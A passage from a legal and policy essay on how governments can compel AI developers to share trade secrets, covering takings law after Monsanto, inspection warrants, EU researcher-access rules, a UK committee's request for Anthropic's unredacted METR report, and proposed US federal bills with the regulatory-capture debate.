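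Before October 1972, the law did not guarantee confidentiality, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect the agency to keep its data confidential. From then until the end of September 1978, the statute let companies mark trade secrets and guaranteed their protection, so the agency could commit a taking by revealing that material or using it to help a rival. After the 1978 change, companies knew what the agency might do with their data and submitted it anyway in exchange for approval, so the Court found no taking, provided that the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

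Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the disclosure and could only claim compensation afterward. If the secret were a frontier training method worth billions, the Treasury could owe that much.

The safest course for a drafter is to state in advance what the government may publish and never retroactively break a promise of confidentiality. Suppose a law passed in 2027 promises to keep everything confidential, and Arden hands over its training recipe and test results in 2028. If Congress orders publication of both in 2030, Arden is in the same position as Monsanto in the middle period. If the 2027 law had said that officials would publish the results but not the recipe, Arden would have little ground to object when they published the results.

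Advance warning may not be enough to defeat a takings claim if the company gets nothing in return for disclosing its secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report each brand's ingredients to the state, which could then publish them. The companies had fair warning, but the judges in the majority did not accept that being allowed to keep selling cigarettes was a benefit that could justify the loss of the secrets. The Supreme Court similarly refused in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) to treat selling raisins as a special government benefit like a pesticide permit. A state law that made AI developers publish their training methods as a condition of doing business would be vulnerable to the same argument. xAI made a takings claim in December 2025, when it sued to block a California law that requires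 summaries of training data.

*Monsanto* is a much stronger objection to compulsory publication than to compulsory confidential access, because the harm in that case came from letting other people have or use the data. A trade secret survives if everyone who sees it must keep it confidential. Companies that cite trade secrets to resist both requirements are reading the case too broadly.

Inspections raise a separate problem under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for their guest records before they face a penalty for refusing. Some closely regulated industries have less protection, but drafters can't assume that courts will treat AI as one of them. Letting a company quickly ask a judge to review a demand would probably solve the problem for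 documents. For a surprise inspection, that review would alert the company in advance, so a law that allows surprise inspections should provide for warrants.

### What vetted researchers get from online platforms

The EU has also tried giving access rights to independent researchers. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets them apply for internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The data must be used to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show they can keep the data safe, and promise to publish their results free of charge. A national regulator vets the application and, if it approves, orders the platform to provide the data.

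The platform has 15 days to object that access would endanger its security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide data that would serve the purpose. The regulator then decides. Under a rule like this, Anthropic could not have cut METR's evidence about computing power without offering a substitute, such as a range, and someone else would have judged whether the substitute was good enough.

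The Digital Services Act took full effect in February 2024, but researchers could not request internal data until October 29, 2025, 20 months later, because the Commission first had to write detailed rules. Vetting can add more months. Article 92 of the AI Act also leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations to later rules.

The clearest results so far come from a simpler part of Article 40, which covers publicly visible platform data, such as posts. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to this data. It had already preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made access too burdensome. The fine shows that the Commission will punish obstruction, but large companies that resist sharing public posts will probably fight harder over internal data. Vetted access is still too new to judge by what researchers have found through it.

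Article 40 would need some changes to work for frontier AI. A platform's data sits in databases that a researcher can analyze in a secure room, while an evaluator often needs to run a model that could help someone build a weapon. The researcher's promise to publish findings could also be dangerous if the finding is a working attack. Article 40 would suit training records and incident logs better than models with reduced safeguards.

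### Parliament asks for METR's evidence

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on gaps in Britain's AI safety rules on November 18, 2026. Nine days later it encountered one of those gaps when its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic in a letter for the unredacted version of METR's report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne was willing to accept the missing material in another form. He also asked for the basis of each redaction and set a deadline of December 4.

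Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote in the letter *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. The letter gave this one reason for all the redactions. White also acknowledged that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

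Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter under the same title, making the good point that a reason not to *publish* the material is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11. As of December 5, Anthropic had not publicly answered.

Both letters are requests, but the Commons' standing orders also give the committee the power to "send for persons, papers and records". If someone in Britain disobeys a formal order, the committee can report the matter to the whole House, which can find that person in contempt. But the House has few punishments it is willing to use. It last fined someone in 1666, and in 2019 it admonished the political adviser Dominic Cummings after finding him in contempt for refusing to give evidence to a committee. The House also can't enforce an order against people or documents in California.

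Committees have nonetheless obtained a technology company's secrets before. In November 2018, the founder of Six4Three, a small company suing Facebook, visited London with internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. A Commons committee, with help from the official who enforces the House's orders, ordered the founder to hand them over and published many of them in December.

Anthropic might cite that case as a reason for caution. A committee that accepts evidence in confidence can later vote to publish it, and parliamentary privilege would keep a court from blocking publication. Anthropic could manage this risk by letting the committee's 11 members, or a technical adviser they trust, read the report in a closed room without taking a copy. The US Congress can get drug companies' secrets from the FDA, but only because another law made the companies submit them. Britain has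 no such law for AI, so no British regulator has such files for the committee to request.

### Proposals in Washington and the charge of capture

Several bills in Congress would create federal access duties. On September 24, 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A year-long violation could cost about $91 million, which is far more than the state laws allow but less than 3% of revenue for the largest developers. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing program before release, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Both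 bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first.

At the end of November, Dario Amodei published a plan for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators inside the company. The government could block training it judged too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants what White calls a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

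Evaluators would gain mainly because the developer could no longer dismiss them. The plan would do less for the public unless the law also limited redactions. METR already had deep access to Anthropic when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The letter refusing Parliament the missing pages cited Amodei's essay as part of the company's response to fast AI progress. A company that wants mandatory evaluators should be willing to say who else may read their findings.

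David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025, when he said that Anthropic was using fear to promote regulation and blamed it for a wave of state laws that hurt startups. The economic argument behind the charge is reasonable. Large companies can absorb the cost of audits and lawyers more easily than small ones, and a rule that slows every company down helps whichever is ahead. If the leading developers also advise the government on which training is too risky, they could block a competitor in the name of safety.

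Amodei answered in 2025 that Anthropic supports exemptions for smaller companies, and he cited SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The new rules would also bind Anthropic, whose own models would have to wait. Exemptions work well for startups that build products on other companies' models, but less well for a rich newcomer that is about to catch up, because a company spending billions on training would cross any sensible threshold just as it became a serious rival.

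The charge is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. A power to block training could protect Anthropic's position if officials used it badly. A duty to open training logs to an inspector mostly burdens the few companies that have frontier training logs, including Anthropic. Developers could still capture access rules by choosing their own inspectors or writing the standard, as the Illinois audit largely allows. Congress could guard against that by having an agency assign the evaluators and pay them from a compulsory fee.
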